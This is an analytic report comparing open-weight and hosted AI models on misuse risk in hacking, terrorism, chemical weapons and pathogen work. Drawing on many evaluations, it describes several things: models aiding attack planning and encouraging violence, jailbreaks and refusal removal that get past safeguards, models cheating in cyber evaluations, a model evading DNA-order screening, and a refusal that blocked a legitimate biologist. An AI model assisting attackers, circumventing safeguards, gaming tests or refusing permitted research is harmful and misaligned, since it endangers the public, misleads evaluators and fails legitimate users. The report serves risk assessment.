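All of these tests measure models working alone, not how much they help a human attacker. GLM-5.2 often stalled after making real progress, and an experienced hacker who knew the next step could do it and hand the work back. For skilled attackers, open-weight models are therefore probably closer substitutes for hosted models than the network tests suggest.

A beginner has to rely on the model for everything, so the tests are a better guide to what a beginner could achieve than to what an expert could. A model that can finish an attack by itself removes the need for expertise, and hosted models have been first to do this at each level of difficulty. Their safeguards therefore probably do more to stop beginners than experts.

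Real defenders would make attacks harder. The Last Ones has no security team or defensive software, and models are not penalized for setting off alarms. The newer ranges have defensive software, but nobody responds to its alerts. The NCSC says that current AI-driven attacks are noisy and easy to detect, so a security team that watches its alerts could stop many of them. Defenders would hold back both open-weight and hosted models, so their absence affects the thresholds more than the comparison between models.

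The comparison itself also has limitations. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from open-weight models, and says its July results probably underestimate them slightly. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with its trained refusals in place, although an attacker could remove them. A criminal group that spent months improving one open-weight model for hacking might therefore get better results than these evaluators did.

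AISI has also found that models cheated in all of its cyber evaluations, and that giving them more computing power changes how capable they seem. Both problems make exact scores less trustworthy, but they are unlikely to explain a difference as large as the one between 0 of 41 and 20 of 41.

### Refusals in the same tests

Open-weight models rarely refused to help in any of these evaluations. In SaferAI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks. Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the cyber test on it, according to The Next Web.

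CAISI got a more mixed result for GLM-5.2, which refused most of 30 questions that stated a malicious purpose. It still refused most of them when CAISI added publicly known jailbreaks, which often made its answers less detailed. But GLM-5.2 never refused when CAISI gave it ten ExploitBench tasks, which require many actions and don't state a malicious purpose. SaferAI's tasks may have been more like the ExploitBench tasks than like CAISI's questions.

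Other open-weight models behaved similarly. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused one of AISI's single tasks, but a few repeated attempts got past the refusal. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting exploits or network attacks, and Kimi K3.1 Pro refused nothing on the new ranges. An attacker would not need an altered copy of these models to use them this way.

With their filters off, the leading hosted models averaged 76.2% on ExploitBench, while Kimi K3 scored 32.2%. If a blocked attempt yields nothing, an attacker would reach more milestones on average with the hosted models only by getting past their safeguards more than 42% of the time (32.2 ÷ 76.2). Attackers with modest aims may therefore not bother trying. But Kimi K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution, so attackers who need it have every reason to keep trying to get past the hosted safeguards, even if the chance of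 success is small.

Moonshot has tried to limit what its model can do instead of relying on refusals. It removed hacking data before releasing the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026).

Yet Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 on AISI's ranges. AISI tested it through Moonshot's service, not from the downloaded weights, but it considers the same abilities openly available now. The model might have done even better without the cuts, and the cuts may have had more effect on exploit development. But much of hacking is ordinary programming and system administration, which Moonshot can't leave out of a model it wants to sell to programmers.

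## Explosives, chemical weapons and attack planning

In the hacking tests, a model could carry out a whole attack by itself. With a bomb or a chemical weapon, a person still has to get the materials, build the device and use it, so a model mostly gives advice. Much of that advice was in print or online long before chatbots existed, so open-weight models can probably give it too. Researchers have mostly measured whether models refuse to give it, and have seldom compared how much open-weight and hosted models help.

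### How willing models are to help

In July 2026 Tech Against Terrorism, a British nonprofit that works to disrupt terrorist activity online, published the pilot run of a benchmark for terrorist misuse of AI. Its press release, *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026), calls the benchmark the first AI test built specifically for this purpose.

The pilot covered 27 models, 23 open-weight and four hosted. Tech Against Terrorism tested 26 of the 152 ways it had listed to misuse AI for terrorism, and graded nearly 2,500 responses, about 90 per model. Each response was a reply to a single question in English, and the testers didn't follow up, try a jailbreak or ask again after a refusal. In some questions they stated a wish to cause harm, in some they gave no purpose, and in some they claimed to be researchers.

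The models refused fully in 57% of responses. In another 15%, they opened with a refusal but then supplied the material. About a third of all responses, or roughly three-quarters of those that weren't full refusals, gave an attacker usable help beyond what a web search would easily find.

Models complied with 17% of requests when the user stated a harmful purpose and 42% when the user claimed to be a researcher, although the technical content was the same. These averages include two open-weight models whose safeguards other people had removed, which complied with 89% and 100% of requests. If every model got the same questions, and those two complied equally often whatever the stated purpose, then compliance among the other 25 more than tripled, from about 11% to about 38%.

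Refusals also varied by subject. Models refused about 80% of requests about explosives, but only about a third of those about improvised chemical weapons, edged weapons or getting firearms. They complied with about two-thirds of requests about planning, autonomous operations and avoiding detection. Developers seem to have trained their models to refuse mainly the questions they expected. Requests about planning and avoiding detection are also harder to refuse because they resemble ordinary requests for project management or privacy advice.

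### Comparing the answers with a web search

To measure what a model added, Tech Against Terrorism had software run web searches equivalent to each prompt and collect what a competent person could find in a similar time. Graders then compared the model's answer with the search results. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear material, they also had to consider accuracy, because a confident but wrong answer doesn't help an attacker.

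On those subjects and explosives, 15 of the 27 models gave at least one answer that went beyond what was publicly available online. Nine gave accurate instructions that someone could act on. One such answer out of many is a low bar, but an attacker may need only one. Only four of the models were hosted, so at least 11 of the 15 were open-weight. For at least some of these requests, the best alternative to a hosted model is therefore now an open-weight model rather than a search engine.

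The search comparison is a sensible baseline, but it may overstate the models' usefulness because the software had limited time, while a determined person can search for weeks, ask on forums and read books.

### Is open versus closed the dividing line?

Anthropic's Claude, which is hosted, and Falcon3, an open-weight model from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, ranked safest in the pilot. A model from the Chinese company MiniMax came close behind. The two altered models and two from the French company Mistral ranked lowest. Tech Against Terrorism concluded that the difference between safer and less safe models was not whether they were open or closed.

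That is true of models as their developers released them, and it matters for someone who types a question into whichever chatbot they already use. It doesn't hold for someone willing to download an altered model, because other people can remove Falcon3's refusals and share the result, which they can't do with Claude. Four hosted models are also too few to show much about hosted models in general.

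In a larger run in October 2026, Tech Against Terrorism gave more than 130 models hundreds of requests each, and three in five failed. According to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*, a model failed if it gave one complete, specific answer about a mass-casualty subject or scored below 90 out of 100. A model could therefore fail after refusing almost every request.

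Every altered model failed the terrorism safety tests. The Express Tribune's *3 in 5 AI models fail terrorism safety tests* (2026) reports that Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 8B scored 97 before its safeguards were removed and about 3 afterwards. This result is more informative than the overall failure rate because it compares two versions of the same model. The unaltered version already had whatever knowledge the altered one used, and only its refusals kept it from the user.

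A score of 3 does not show that the answers were correct. Llama 3.1 8B is a small model from 2024, and a model that small may answer every question about explosives but get many wrong. Altered copies of larger models would probably be more accurate, but they need more expensive hardware.

Tech Against Terrorism found more than 29,000 repositories on Hugging Face promoting models without censorship or safeguards (Kitson, 2026, *Almost two-thirds of AI systems fail terrorism-related safety tests*). That is over four times the 6,500 tagged models that Stokel-Walker reported in July, but the two counts probably had different criteria, so they don't show how fast the number is growing. Hugging Face replied that it moderates content that breaks its rules, and that some of Tech Against Terrorism's recommendations could undermine open research.

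Tech Against Terrorism designed, paid for and graded the pilot, and its director has been the main presenter of the results. It also wants governments to track altered models and offers to help developers test theirs, so it has some reason to emphasise failures. On the other hand, testing with single questions probably understates how much help a persistent user could get. The bigger limitation is that the benchmark mostly measures whether models comply. Nobody tried to carry out the instructions, so the results don't measure how often a person who followed them would succeed.

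### Chemical weapons

The pilot's results suggest that refusals cover improvised chemical weapons poorly, but the published figure combines open-weight and hosted models. Developers test whether their models will help with chemical weapons, but they don't have to publish the results, and public comparisons between open-weight and hosted models are scarce.

Many existing tests measure recall. *Mind the Chemical Gap*, a newsletter post by osint4cbrne, likens them to a closed-book exam that checks whether a dangerous fact is in the model. A model that passes could still be of little use to someone whose procedure has gone wrong.

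A chemical attack also requires more than knowledge. An article by GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, summarises recent UN and EU work showing that non-state groups seeking chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons need specialised expertise, controlled substances and suitably equipped facilities. A model can supply some of the expertise, but not the skill that comes from practice, the substances or the facilities.

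For someone who lacks materials and equipment, neither open-weight nor hosted models give enough help to reach the threshold, so a hosted model's refusal prevents nothing. A trained chemist with a laboratory needs much less help, and an open-weight model may well give enough. Hosted safeguards matter most for people in between, who have materials and somewhere to work but get stuck on problems that only the best models can solve. This group is probably small, but one successful attack could kill many people. No public trial seems to have measured how much better hosted models are than open-weight models at solving such problems.

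Improvised chemical weapons generally require less equipment than military ones, so more people could attempt them. They probably also require less expertise, so a stronger model would add less.

Leaving chemical-weapons material out of an open-weight model's training data could help, but a model that is good at ordinary chemistry could probably work out some of what was left out. The difficulty is much the same with Moonshot's cuts to Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking skills.

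*A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee, Weinstock and colleagues, 2026), published by Harvard's Belfer Center, examines how specific mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to a cyber, biological or chemical attack. Including distributors makes sense because a site that hosts altered models can still take them down. The paper ends with nine falsifiable predictions about the first major AI-enabled attack and two hypothetical scenarios.

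### The objection that it is all online already

In spring 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, produced some of the best evidence on whether refusals withhold only what anyone could find with a search engine, as critics often say. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* describes covert tests in which investigators asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok for help with attacks. Two of the chatbots produced information for mass-casualty bombings and the other two for attacks on the electrical grid. GAO used research, surveillance and expert interviews to check that the plans were viable.

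GAO found that the information wasn't new, but that the chatbots turned it into viable plans within hours instead of weeks or months. The objection is therefore right about the individual facts, but the chatbots also found the relevant ones and combined them. The amount of time they saved is less certain. Each plan took under 12 hours, and GAO notes that the time could vary with the topic and the user's experience. Timing a second team that had only a search engine would give a firmer figure.

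GAO's requests triggered safeguards on every platform, including refusals, removed answers and suspended accounts, but the investigators bypassed them with common techniques. So the safeguards kept little information from patient, fairly skilled users. A real plotter would still have left blocked requests, and perhaps a suspended account, that the provider could notice.

All four chatbots are hosted. The best open-weight models are now roughly as capable overall as hosted models were in spring 2026, so they can probably combine public information into a plan about as well. The small altered models that run on a home computer are likely to do this less well.

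People who take the risk more seriously argue that a chatbot offers more than facts. In another article, GNET argues that the information is often already online, but people lack an easy way to act on it. The article draws on tests from February 2026 by Alice, an AI safety company with a commercial interest in finding such problems. A chatbot can correct a would-be attacker's misunderstandings and encourage the attacker by treating the attack as a reasonable project. Many small nudges could add up over a long conversation.

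A model has to be right to correct a user's mistakes, so a stronger hosted model could be noticeably better at it. Encouraging the user takes almost no ability. In tests by CNN and CCDH, the nonprofit that studied Grok's images, researchers posed as teenagers planning violent attacks, and DeepSeek's chatbot wished the user "Happy (and safe) shooting!" after giving advice on choosing a rifle.

Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* reports that, across ten chatbots, about 75% of responses gave actionable help and 12% discouraged violence. This help included school campus maps, which are usually easy to find, so the 75% figure doesn't mean that most responses gave much uplift. According to ASIS International, a professional association for security managers, only Claude and Snapchat's My AI refused more than half the time. Claude discouraged violence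 in 76% of responses and often suggested a crisis helpline.

Someone whom Claude turned away could have used one of the eight more compliant chatbots instead. A determined attacker would probably do that, but a teenager who is still undecided might not. Discouraging that teenager from violence could matter more than withholding the information, and an altered open-weight model is unlikely to discourage anyone.

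*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, predicts that AI's overall effect on terrorism will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". GAO's results fit that view fairly well, since the chatbots made planning faster without revealing anything new. But faster planning could still matter for people who would otherwise have given up during weeks of searching.

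### What chatbots contributed to real attacks

ChatGPT is often the chatbot named in public accounts of real attacks. Matthew Livelsberger, who blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas in January 2025, had used it for guidance on explosives and tactics, according to the Irish Examiner's *'Happy (and safe) shooting!'* In May 2025, a 16-year-old stabbed three girls at a school in Pirkkala, Finland, after allegedly using a chatbot to write a manifesto and a plan. *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (McElroy, 2026) reports Tech Against Terrorism's finding that an al-Qaeda-aligned cell used ChatGPT to research bomb-making before the deadly explosion at New Delhi's Red Fort in November 2025.

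These accounts describe what the attackers asked for, but not what they would have done without a chatbot. In Las Vegas and New Delhi, ChatGPT may have saved the attackers some research. A stabbing takes no technical knowledge, so in Pirkkala the chatbot probably helped only with the writing and planning.

*"Tell me how to make a bomb" Terrorist use of conversational AI*, by the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism in The Hague, counts at least eleven plots involving generative AI in Europe and North America since the start of 2025. Details are often missing. For example, police in Montreal arrested a teenager in August 2026 on suspicion of planning a school attack and alleged that the suspect had used AI in the potential planning, but they have not disclosed how. Tech Against Terrorism lists more than 30 cases worldwide, involving at least 11 AI tools and linked to more than 70 deaths,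 though those people might have died even if the attackers had not used AI.

The cases also can't show that attackers prefer hosted models. Far more people use ChatGPT than run a model at home, and a hosted service may keep conversations that investigators can later obtain, while a model on someone's own computer may leave investigators nothing to find. In October, Tech Against Terrorism reported no evidence of extremist groups using the models it had tested, apart from one extremist chatbot, but private use would be hard to detect.

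Organised groups may get more out of AI than lone attackers do. In *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, Juelich (2026) interviewed former members of the Nigerian jihadist group Boko Haram in summer 2025 and early 2026. They said they had begun using AI years earlier. ICCT's summary of the research says that militants used chatbots to make their explosive devices more powerful and to improve their tactics, and that they could easily get past the chatbots' safeguards. It also says that jihadist groups give their regional affiliates training and guidelines on AI. These are former members' accounts, and they may overstate how much AI helped. Boko Haram could build bombs long before chatbots existed, so chatbots were probably improving the group's existing skills.

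Providers have sometimes noticed a dangerous user without preventing an attack. beSpacific's *Killer Apps*, a summary of CCDH's report, says that OpenAI staff flagged a user in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, whose use of ChatGPT suggested they might become violent. OpenAI banned the account but did not alert the police. Months later, the user allegedly killed eight people and injured at least 25. A warning might not have stopped the attack, since police would have had to judge how serious the threat was and find grounds to act. But OpenAI had information it could have given them, and no company would have had that information if the user had run an open-weight model at home.

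## Laboratory help with dangerous pathogens

A model could help someone with little laboratory experience reproduce a pathogen that scientists have already described, or it could help a trained scientist develop a new biological weapon. The novice needs a lot of help with basic practical work, while the scientist already has those skills and needs rarer knowledge or faster planning. An open-weight model might therefore fully replace a hosted one in one case but not the other.

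Most of the evidence comes from asking models difficult biology questions. Very few studies have observed people doing laboratory work with a model's help, and the largest used only hosted models.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

The best-known set of questions is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), from the Center for AI Safety and SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks. SecureBio describes it as 322 questions, some with images, about practical problems in virology laboratories. They cover methods that could serve both useful research and misuse, but leave out openly hazardous material. Each question lists four to ten statements, and an answer is correct only if it selects every true statement and no false ones. Random guessing would succeed at most about 6% of the time.

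*AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports the 2025 results that made the test well known. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% overall and beat 94% of the experts when given the same questions.

The model was clearly better than most of the experts, but the strict marking makes that difference look larger than it is. If every question had six statements and mistakes were independent, a score of 22.1% would mean judging about 78% of individual statements correctly, and 43.8% would mean about 87%.

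### Hosted and open-weight scores

SecureBio has since written three similar tests. The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test (MBCT) covers routine laboratory methods. The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT) covers practical work with pathogens that biosecurity experts consider especially open to misuse. World-Class Biology (WCB) asks for written answers to research problems that only a few specialists could solve.

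The table's scores for hosted models come from SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* and, for HPCT, from SecureBio's April 2026 assessment of a pre-release version of GPT-5.5. The scores for open-weight models come from Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026). Reflection develops open-weight models and compared its new model, Beam, with 12 others.

| Test | Leading hosted model | Best open-weight model | Typical expert, at most |
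|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | GPT-5.6 Sol, about 54% | GLM-5.2, 56.4% (text only) | 22.1% |
| MBCT | GPT-5.6 Sol, about 60% | Kimi K3, 59.3% | 33% |
| HPCT | GPT-5.5, 64.7% | Beam, 61.0% | 31% |
| WCB | GPT-5.6 Sol, 68% | Kimi K3, 47.9% | 14% |

The two columns of model scores are not fully comparable. SecureBio tested the hosted models with OpenAI's biology filters switched off, which is the right setup for estimating C. Reflection used only the 107 VCT questions that need no image, so GLM-5.2's apparent lead on VCT may mean nothing. For WCB, Reflection had three open-weight models grade the answers, and their grading may have been stricter or more lenient than SecureBio's.

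Even so, open-weight models are about level with hosted ones on tests of practical laboratory knowledge. Kimi K3, from July 2026, beat GPT-5.5's April score of 56.2% on MBCT. On HPCT, the weakest of Reflection's 13 models still scored 48.3%, far above the typical expert's score, so a person looking for this kind of answer has plenty of substitutes.

On WCB, in sharp contrast, GPT-5.6 Sol leads Kimi K3 by 20 points, and older hosted models also scored higher than Kimi K3. SecureBio reports that GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, correctly answered 56.2% of the questions it did not refuse. Kimi K3 was therefore more than seven months behind on this test when it was released. Reflection did not test the newer Kimi K3.1 Pro, which may have closed some of the gap.

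GPT-5.2 refused about 16% of the WCB questions. Counting those refusals as failures would lower its score to about 47%, almost exactly the same as Kimi K3's. Only a user who could get past the refusals would therefore have done noticeably better with GPT-5.2 than with Kimi K3.

Hosted models have kept improving at hacking since the summer, but there is less evidence of continued improvement in biology. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found mixed changes from earlier models and no distinct increase in capability.

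### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Anyone can train an open-weight model further, so its test scores at release may understate what it could do for a well-equipped attacker. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this for gpt-oss before OpenAI released it in August 2025. They assumed an attacker who knew how to train models and could spend millions of dollars on computing, but could not build a comparable model from scratch.

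The team removed the refusals of gpt-oss-120b, then trained it to do as well as possible on biology tasks while using a web browser. They kept this version private and compared it with a version of o3 without refusals and with three open-weight models of the time: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

On OpenAI's four biology tests, the altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one and did worse on the rest. On SecureBio's four tests, it did about as well as o3 and about three to five points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser. It was still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. On most tests, another open-weight model already matched or nearly matched the unaltered gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss would add only a little to what people could already get.

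OpenAI rates a model's biological capability as "High" if the model gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisory group judged even the altered gpt-oss to be below that level. OpenAI also put o3 below it, but was already treating ChatGPT Agent, a newer hosted product, as High. ChatGPT Agent's safeguards could therefore still block help that gpt-oss did not provide.

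The comparison with other open-weight models was uneven because only gpt-oss got the extra training. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that this underestimates the worst case for the other models. It also overstates how much gpt-oss added to what open-weight models could already do. The study used only test questions, so it can't show whether the altered model would have helped anyone in a laboratory.

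Another result is discouraging for data filtering. When OpenAI trained gpt-oss, it cut several biology-related datasets by about half. With refusals removed from both models, gpt-oss still did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a hosted model of similar general ability trained without this cut. Halving the material is a much weaker measure than removing it, so this result is weak evidence about stricter filtering.

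No comparable study seems to exist for Kimi K3 or the GLM models. Reflection tested them roughly as their developers released them, so a well-funded group could probably get better performance from them than the table shows. It is hard to say how much better. OpenAI's extra training raised scores on many tests, but part of the improvement came from the model no longer refusing.

### Which models refuse

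Open-weight models have mostly refused dangerous biology questions less often than hosted ones. A safety evaluation of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in April 2026 found that it had dual-use ability similar to that of GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 but refused less often. In SaferAI's tests, reported by The Next Web, GLM-5.2 similarly refused none of the dual-use biology tasks.

CAISI gave GLM-5.2 a private set of sensitive biology questions. The model answered more of them, and in more detail, than American models with their public filters on, but fewer than other Chinese models. The graders checked whether a model complied and how much relevant detail it gave, but not whether the answer was accurate, so a long answer full of mistakes could score as well as a correct one.

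CAISI did measure accuracy in general science. GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, compared with 90.9% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 95.5% for GPT-5.5. GLM-5.2's detailed answers to sensitive questions may therefore often be right too, but a multiple-choice science test is fairly weak evidence about laboratory advice.

The broadest comparison of refusals is BioTIER, a set of 542 questions written by PhD-level specialists. Models should refuse 398 of them when the general public asks, and answer the other 144. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports results for 52 models. The most cautious hosted models refused almost all the dangerous questions, while the best open-weight model refused fewer than half.

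Some open-weight developers have since done better. In Reflection AI's tests, Muse Glimmer refused 77.1% of the dangerous questions, Beam 64.6% and gpt-oss-120b 61.3%. The other ten models refused 35.9% or fewer. SecureBio found that the hosted GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66%, so Beam may refuse a person who simply types in a question about as often as a leading hosted model does. But someone who downloads Beam can remove its refusals, and the hosted model's provider can strengthen that model's refusals at any time. Google did so for Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose refusals on BioTIER rose by almost 30% within three months.

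Hosted providers take these questions seriously because of what they think their models can do. *BioTIER* (2026), the paper behind the test, notes that Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.8 stronger protections on evidence that it could plausibly help people with basic technical backgrounds pursue known biological weapons. OpenAI rates GPT-5.5 as High. Only trials with people can settle whether high scores on practical questions indicate that danger. If they do, several open-weight models are already dangerous in the same way. If they don't, the hosted models may not be so dangerous in novices' hands either.

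### Novices in the laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports by far the largest laboratory trial. The researchers recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks, from June to August 2025, in a fully equipped laboratory. They randomly assigned 76 to a group that could use the internet but no AI. The other 77 could also use any model from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, including o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off. Nobody taught either group how to do the work, and the assessors did not know which group had produced the results.

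Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) finished the three tasks that together model the production of a virus, which was the study's main measure. On the task that most people completed, the AI group had a higher success rate (68.8% against 55.3%) and succeeded about six days sooner. This difference could be due to chance, though it was statistically significant among participants who attended regularly. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

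Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimate that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They made this calculation after seeing the results, and the trial was too small to settle the matter. They had planned for 18.8% of participants to finish without AI and 40.4% with it, but so few finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

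In mid-2025, the best hosted models probably gave novices some help, but rarely enough for them to succeed. Refusals would have prevented little, because nearly everyone failed even with the classifiers off. The trial was also easier than real misuse in some respects, because participants had a stocked laboratory and did each task separately, without having to combine them into one project.

Models of the same generation seemed to help far more with work done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), 57 novices worked on eight sets of biology problems, for up to 13 hours on the longest. With hosted models, the novices were 4.16 times as accurate as with the internet alone, and they beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. Almost 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive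 information despite the models' safeguards, so the safeguards blocked little of it in this setting.

There is reason to expect better laboratory results from newer models. SecureBio and the research organisation RAND re-examined the AI conversations from the laboratory trial and reported that the models often gave wrong advice, including recommending the wrong materials (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026, *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*). Bad advice was therefore part of what held the novices back, along with a lack of hands-on skill. Models from 2026 did better on the same kind of problem.

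No published laboratory trial has compared novices using open-weight models with novices using hosted ones. The closest study is a small planning exercise by Reflection AI, which involved no laboratory work and compared two open-weight models, Beam and Kimi K3. Twenty people without scientific training, ten with each model, had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus. An expert scored the plans against 14 criteria.

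Nine of the ten Beam users and eight of the ten Kimi K3 users scored zero. The average was 0.4 for Beam and 6.6 for Kimi K3, but one Kimi K3 user scored 56, about 85% of that group's points. Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material help. The exercise can't really support this, since no group worked without a model or with a hosted one. The average is also a poor summary of this kind of harm, because if one novice in ten can get much further than the rest, that person matters more than the nine who got nowhere. A trial with ten people per model can barely detect such a person.

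### Why test scores may not carry over to the bench

Before asking a model for help, a novice at the bench has to notice that something went wrong, decide which details matter and describe them in technical language. In a test question, the expert who wrote it has already done this. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices also struggle to recognise a wrong answer or to know what to ask next. In Zhang and colleagues' study, models working alone often did better than novices using them, so the novices were missing some of what the models could provide.

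Some skills are also hard to convey in text. Both groups in the laboratory trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Participants with access to AI could show the models photographs of their work, but 40% never did.

Laboratory work also involves many steps in sequence. If a procedure had 20 steps and a person got each one right 90% of the time, they would complete it on about 12% of attempts. Repeated attempts help only if the person can tell which step failed. A model that answers single questions well may be much less useful for finding a mistake made three days earlier.

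Newer tests try to get closer to ordinary lab work. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces 100 tasks based on raw experimental data, because ordinary work involves failed experiments and conflicting observations that published images leave out. But companies have relied heavily on question tests in their own safety decisions. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that automatically graded questions made up about 40% of the biological risk evaluations in Anthropic's published model reports, 50% in OpenAI's and 80% in Google DeepMind's.

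The laboratory trial could also understate the risk. Participants had four hours of training in using AI and could work only during sessions. Those who used the models more did not do noticeably better. A motivated person with a year to spend, or with more practice at questioning models, might get considerably more from them. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

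### Trained scientists

Many of these obstacles matter less to a trained scientist, who can describe a problem precisely, spot a bad suggestion and do the practical work. Experts may therefore get more use out of the same model, even though they have less to learn.

There is less public evidence about how much models help experts than about how much they help novices, and it comes mostly from hosted models. Three SecureBio scientists spent about 22 hours questioning two early versions of GPT-5.5. In one exchange, a model proposed experiments that largely matched a real, unpublished follow-up study. SecureBio later reported that GPT-5.6 Sol gave "meaningful expert uplift on dual-use tasks", though it still needed human judgement. These are impressions from a few specialists, without a comparison group.

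Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a controlled comparison in which PhD-level biologists wrote plans for a catastrophic biological scenario. Those with a model scored 0.64 on average, against 0.37 for those with only the internet. None of the plans was fully workable. This comparison also tested only written plans, and no published trial seems to have measured how much a model helps trained scientists in the lab.

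It is uncertain whether an open-weight model would do as well. Hosted models have their clearest lead on WCB, the test closest to what a specialist might want, and they may also lead on long computer-based work. In one of SecureBio's tasks, a model must get a genetic design past the screening that DNA suppliers use to catch dangerous orders. A version of GPT-5.6 Sol without refusals or filters succeeded in the large majority of attempts, though its method would be inconvenient in practice. Kimi K3 was the best open-weight model on the same task in Reflection AI's tests, with an average score of 46.2%, but the graders were different. The public version of GPT-5.6 Sol refused the task outright, so the hosted safeguard probably does withhold some help here.

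For more ordinary expert work, hosted models may no longer be ahead of open ones. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) describes a small test in which a molecular biologist graded research reports on a technique used in medical diagnosis. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro each got 85% at their highest settings and Claude Opus 5 got 75%, while Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. The test used only one question and one grader, so it is very weak evidence about quality. But it does show how a refusal can hinder legitimate scientists, who in this case could get an answer elsewhere for five cents.

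Refusals also seem to be less effective against experts. SecureBio found that GPT-5.5 tended to discuss concepts but withhold practical steps. That probably limits help for novices, who need the steps, but experienced researchers can supply the steps themselves and may gain a lot from good high-level direction. An expert's dangerous request is also harder to distinguish from ordinary research. SecureBio proposes trusted access, and BioTIER marks 149 of its questions as ones models should refuse for the public but answer for verified researchers.

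A trained scientist may therefore get more help from a hosted model than from an open-weight one, but also has a better chance of getting past the safeguards. They could also combine either kind of model with specialised protein and genome models.

### What it would take to measure a lag

No one has published a measurement of open-weight models' lag in biology comparable to those for cyber. SecureBio writes that hosted models' capabilities are "around 4 months" ahead, but does not explain how it measured this. The figure matches Epoch AI's for general ability and may come from there.

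SecureBio probably has the data to calculate one. Its public dashboard includes a Bio Capabilities Index, which SecureBio says uses the same method as the Epoch index. The number would need careful interpretation because it would average very different gaps. Kimi K3 was about level with the best hosted models on routine laboratory questions but more than seven months behind them on rare expert knowledge.

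An open-weight model's lag in test scores may also differ from its lag in uplift. Measuring the lag in uplift would take a trial with three groups, one using the internet alone, one using the best open-weight model and one using the best hosted model. Researchers would have to turn off the hosted model's safeguards, remove the open-weight model's refusals and perhaps give the open-weight model extra training of the kind OpenAI gave gpt-oss. They would need separate trials for novices and trained scientists, with harmless tasks standing in for dangerous work. To express the difference in months, they would also have to include older hosted models and see which one the open-weight model matched.

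Such a trial would have to be large. If 5% of novices finished with one model and 10% with another, the trial would need roughly 430 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A trial that measured progress on easier tasks could be smaller. About 200 people per group would be enough to detect a difference like the one between 55.3% and 68.8% in the 2025 trial.

The delay before publication is just as much of a problem. Hong and colleagues' trial ended in August 2025, and their paper came out the following February. If open-weight models trail hosted ones by about four months in biology as well, they would have caught up with the hosted models in the trial before the paper came out.

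## Specialised biological design models

Biologists use AI models that learn from proteins and genomes instead of text, and these models, like chatbots, could help someone develop a biological weapon. Developers have often published the leading biological design tools from the start, whereas general-purpose models are usually hosted first, with an open-weight substitute following some months later.

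### What protein and genome models do

A protein is a chain of amino acids, and their order largely determines how the chain folds and what the protein does. Protein language models learn the patterns in millions of natural sequences, much as a chatbot learns the patterns in text. Wang, Huot and colleagues write in *Without safeguards, AI-Biology integration risks accelerating future pandemics* (2026) that these models can predict, generate and improve working proteins with minimal human input. Other biological models include Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's shape, and the Arc Institute's Evo 2, which learns from DNA.

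Specialised biological design models take a sequence or a structure as input and return another sequence, a structure or a score. They can't explain a laboratory method or plan a project. Using them requires some programming skill and enough knowledge of biology to prepare the data and judge the results.

The input also reveals little about the user's purpose, which makes refusals hard to apply. In *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) gives the example of a tool that estimates how easily a new virus spreads. Such a tool can guide vaccine development, but it could also help someone design a more harmful variant.

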